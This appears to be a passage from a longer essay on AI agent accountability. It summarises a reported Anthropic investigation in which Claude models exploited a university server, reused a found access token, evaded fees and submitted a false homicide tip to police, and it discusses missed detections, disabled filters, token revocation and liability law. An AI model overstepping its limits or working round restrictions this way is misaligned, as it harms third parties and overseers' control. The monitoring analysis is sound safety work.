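Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is a useful test of what records can do. In July, Anthropic began searching the transcripts it had kept of its models' work for unintended actions on real websites, and the report describes four kinds.

Some models ran commands on other people's servers. Claude Mythos Preview was doing a scientific analysis when a public tool hosted by a university returned an error, according to Park's (박) *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The model used a script on the university's server to extract code, then exploited a flaw to run its calculation there.

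Models also got around restrictions on data. Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to query the server directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee. Several models used free link-shortening services to get past a limit on web address length. Others submitted forms they shouldn't have, including some on an unnamed government website where the model should have stopped before submitting.

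The most serious form submission went to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted the statement "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026), although the page contained no description of a suspect.

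The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A list of permitted actions would have stopped the tip, while this list of prohibitions could have stopped it only if someone had thought of police forms in advance.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the submission, including the time taken to find the tip and to report it. The police called the delay, which they put at two months, "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and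 never forwarded it to investigators, so a spam filter had limited the damage weeks before either organisation's records helped.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases Park describes came from ordinary work such as web searches and form filling. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but accepts that real users give ambiguous tasks every day.

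The company describes the impact as minimal and says that, as far as it knows, no customer data was involved. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency concerned. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. Its new tool blocked every case in the report, which is to be expected because its makers already knew about those cases. Rijo notes that the report omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how common the behaviour is.

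### Do records lead to detection?

The police tip was in two sets of records for weeks without anyone acting on it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that, similarly, Anthropic began its earlier search for more serious incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

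The first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that the scan missed a fourth case, from January 2026, because it accidentally excluded a separate batch of transcripts. Anthropic found the missing batch while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened.

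Conditions for detecting those incidents were favourable. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence, and the company had its own models, staff and transcripts to work with. A patient checking an agent's log would have less help, and an agent that hid its actions would be harder to catch.

The volume of transcripts is part of the difficulty. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the wider search covered 481 million transcripts. A detector that wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000 would produce 4,810 false alarms in a search of that size.

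Logging can also fail together with the safeguard it is meant to check. For about 11 months, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons assistance did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a single setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging. An enforcement point should block the agent's actions whenever it can't write to the log, so that such a failure stops the agent and somebody notices.

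Records are therefore much better for investigating a known incident than for discovering an unknown one. Detecting an incident requires examining actions as they happen. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since added a classifier for sandboxed tests that blocks a suspicious call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

DAAP sends alerts when spending reaches 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, which would be $300, $480 and $600 for the patient's trip. The gift card would set off the first two, but only after the agent had spent the money. The alerts go to endpoints the developer configures, so they may not reach the patient. A message to the patient's phone after every payment and disclosure would be a simple improvement, provided the agent can't read and delete it.

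### How long a stolen token keeps working

Once somebody notices a problem, further damage depends on how quickly services stop accepting the agent's tokens. A service can check a signed token without contacting the authorization server, which is fast and works even if that server is down. But the signature stays valid after the patient revokes the token, so a service that relies on it alone will accept the token until it expires. Checking with the server each time catches the revocation, but it adds a delay and lets the server track everything the agent does.

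Suppose a thief copies a token with 60 minutes left and makes one $50 payment a minute. If no service rechecks the token, the thief gets $3,000. A five-minute token that the thief can't renew limits the theft to $250.

In general, the loss is *r* × min(*T*, *d* + *c*). Here, *r* is the amount taken per minute, *T* is the time left on the token, *d* is the time until the patient revokes it, and *c* is the time until services act on that. If the patient notices after 20 minutes, the results are:

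| How the service checks | Loss |
|---|---|
| Never rechecks the 60-minute token | $3,000 |
| Rechecks, but may rely on an answer up to five minutes old | Up to $1,250 |
| Checks before every payment | $1,000 |
| Never rechecks, but the token lasts five minutes and the thief can't renew it | $250 |

Short-lived tokens work well against a thief who has copied one. They do less against a hijacked agent, because its software keeps requesting new tokens. In the same 20 minutes, a hijacked agent with five-minute tokens could cost the patient up to $1,250. A spending ledger with a $600 limit would stop either attack after 12 payments, even if the patient was asleep.

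Kumar recommends that tokens last at most one hour for payments, sending email and changing files, eight hours for ordinary tasks, and 24 hours for agents that run in the background. Services may reuse the result of a revocation check for at most five minutes, but they are supposed to check online every time for the riskiest actions.

That last rule conflicts with another part of the draft. To prevent replay, the server must reject a token if a service has already presented it for checking, so an agent that paid the airline could not use the same token to pay the hotel. One token per payment would be a reasonable design, but the one-hour lifetime would then not mean what most developers would expect.

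### Access and effects that survive revocation

A patient may revoke an agent's token and still leave the agent logged in. If the agent signed in to the hotel's website with a saved password, revoking the token does not end that session. The patient has to end it through the hotel's website, and changing the password may not be enough on every website.

DAAP's credential vault has a similar gap. An agent can exchange its token for a service's own key, such as a Stripe key. If the patient later revokes every grant to that agent, the vault deletes its copy of the key, but the agent may still have one that works until Stripe or the account holder cancels it. An enforcement point that used the key on the agent's behalf would avoid this.

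Access can also survive revocation through sub-agents. If the hotel agent received its own token from the main agent, revoking only the main agent's token would leave the hotel agent working. DAAP requires the server to revoke, in a single step, all tokens descended from a grant. This works for grants the server knows about, but not for a password that one agent has pasted into a message to another.

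Revocation can also strand the patient. If the agent is cut off after paying for the flight but before booking the hotel, the patient has a ticket but nowhere to stay. A better "stop" button would block new payments and disclosures, preserve the log, list the unfinished steps and let the patient complete them by hand.

Nobody can recall the letter from the stranger's inbox. At most, the patient can use the log to find out who received it and when, then ask for it to be deleted and warn the hospital. Anthropic also had no control over the false police tip once the model had submitted it.

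### Who pays under American rules

American law protects people well against thieves but was not written for agents that exceed their instructions. Regulation E, the federal rule for electronic transfers from bank accounts, limits a customer's loss from a stolen card or password to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft. After that the limit is generally $500, but a customer who does not report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of a statement can be liable for all those made after the 60 days.

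These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. If a customer gives someone a card or password, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, the customer is fully liable even if a relative or co-worker takes more than the customer allowed. A bank could argue that the same rule covers an agent with the patient's password, so the patient bears the $500 loss.

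The patient can counter that the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief got the password by fraud. But the author of the hidden text never obtained the password and only influenced a program that had it. The Ninth Circuit's view of Perplexity's Assistant as the customer's tool might help the bank, although the court was interpreting a hacking law. Until courts or regulators settle the point, a patient who revokes an agent should tell the bank as well as the agent's maker, because the rule depends on whether the bank was told.

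Credit cards offer somewhat more protection. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, though use by someone with apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for something the seller never delivered or didn't deliver as agreed, normally within 60 days of the statement. That helps if the hotel has no room for the patient, but probably not if the agent booked the wrong week, since the hotel supplied what the agent ordered.

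AP2 mandates can prove which basket the agent bought and which limits the patient signed in such a dispute. Who pays if the agent chose badly within those limits still depends on the law, the card network's rules and the parties' contracts. A signed record could even weaken the patient's case, because the seller can present it as proof of consent.

Customers of Robinhood, the American brokerage, put separate funds in an agent's account, set limits and can shut the agent off, but under Robinhood's terms they bear the risk. Someone who moves $600 into such an account therefore knows roughly the most they are likely to lose, and has little prospect of recovering any losses. Terms like these can't remove a customer's rights under Regulation E, but that rule doesn't cover transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell shares.

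### Britain, the European Union and the standards bodies

Under British and EU payment law, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU of the loss from a stolen card or password, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank's record that someone used the customer's card or password does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a court could be similarly cautious about an agent's log.

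Britain also requires banks to reimburse up to £85,000 to people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. Lawmakers designed that scheme for people who are deceived themselves, but when an agent is hijacked, it is the software that is manipulated, and its user may know nothing about the payment. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance, said in 2025 that it would rely on existing rules rather than write new ones for AI. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, took a similar position on agents in January 2026, saying that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data.

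The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them to keep those logs for at least six months. An agent that books hotels is unlikely to count as high-risk. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let a court presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence. They cover injury and damage to property or data but not purely financial loss, so the patient couldn't use them to recover the $500.

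In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for views on how organisations should identify and authorise agents and keep tamper-proof logs of their actions. The request set no requirements. The FIDO Alliance's work on AP2 is further along for payments, but it doesn't cover logging what an agent did with a medical letter.

### Where the loss should fall

Making users pay for damage gives them a reason to choose the agent and set its limits carefully. But a patient can't inspect a model for weaknesses, and people who use agents because they are ill would carry risks they can't control.

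Banks can spread losses across millions of customers and invest in detection, as they already do for stolen cards. But they would object to bearing these losses, because they never saw the patient's instructions and would be paying for another company's mistakes. Many would probably respond by blocking agents.

The agent's maker is better placed to prevent the loss, because it trains the model, builds the enforcement point and keeps the log. Its main objection to liability would be that a customer who regrets a purchase could falsely blame the agent, and the maker would need a detailed record of private conversations to disprove the claim. Full liability might also make agents more expensive or lead makers to refuse useful tasks.

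PSD2, the EU payments directive, suggests a way to combine these. If a licensed company starts an unauthorised payment from a customer's account, the bank refunds the customer first. The company must then compensate the bank if the company was at fault, and it must prove that it authenticated and recorded its part of the payment correctly. Under the same rule for agents, the patient would get the $500 back within days, and the bank would recover it from the agent's maker unless the maker could show that the patient had approved the gift card.

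This arrangement would give the maker a strong incentive to keep a good audit trail, because a missing record would cost it money. To discourage false claims, it would need a cap or a rule that customers bear a small share of the loss. The log would need the privacy protections described above. The arrangement works only for losses that someone can refund. For the emailed letter, the law would have to set an amount of compensation for a disclosed diagnosis, and the patient might have to prove harm that doesn't appear until an employer or insurer acts on the diagnosis.
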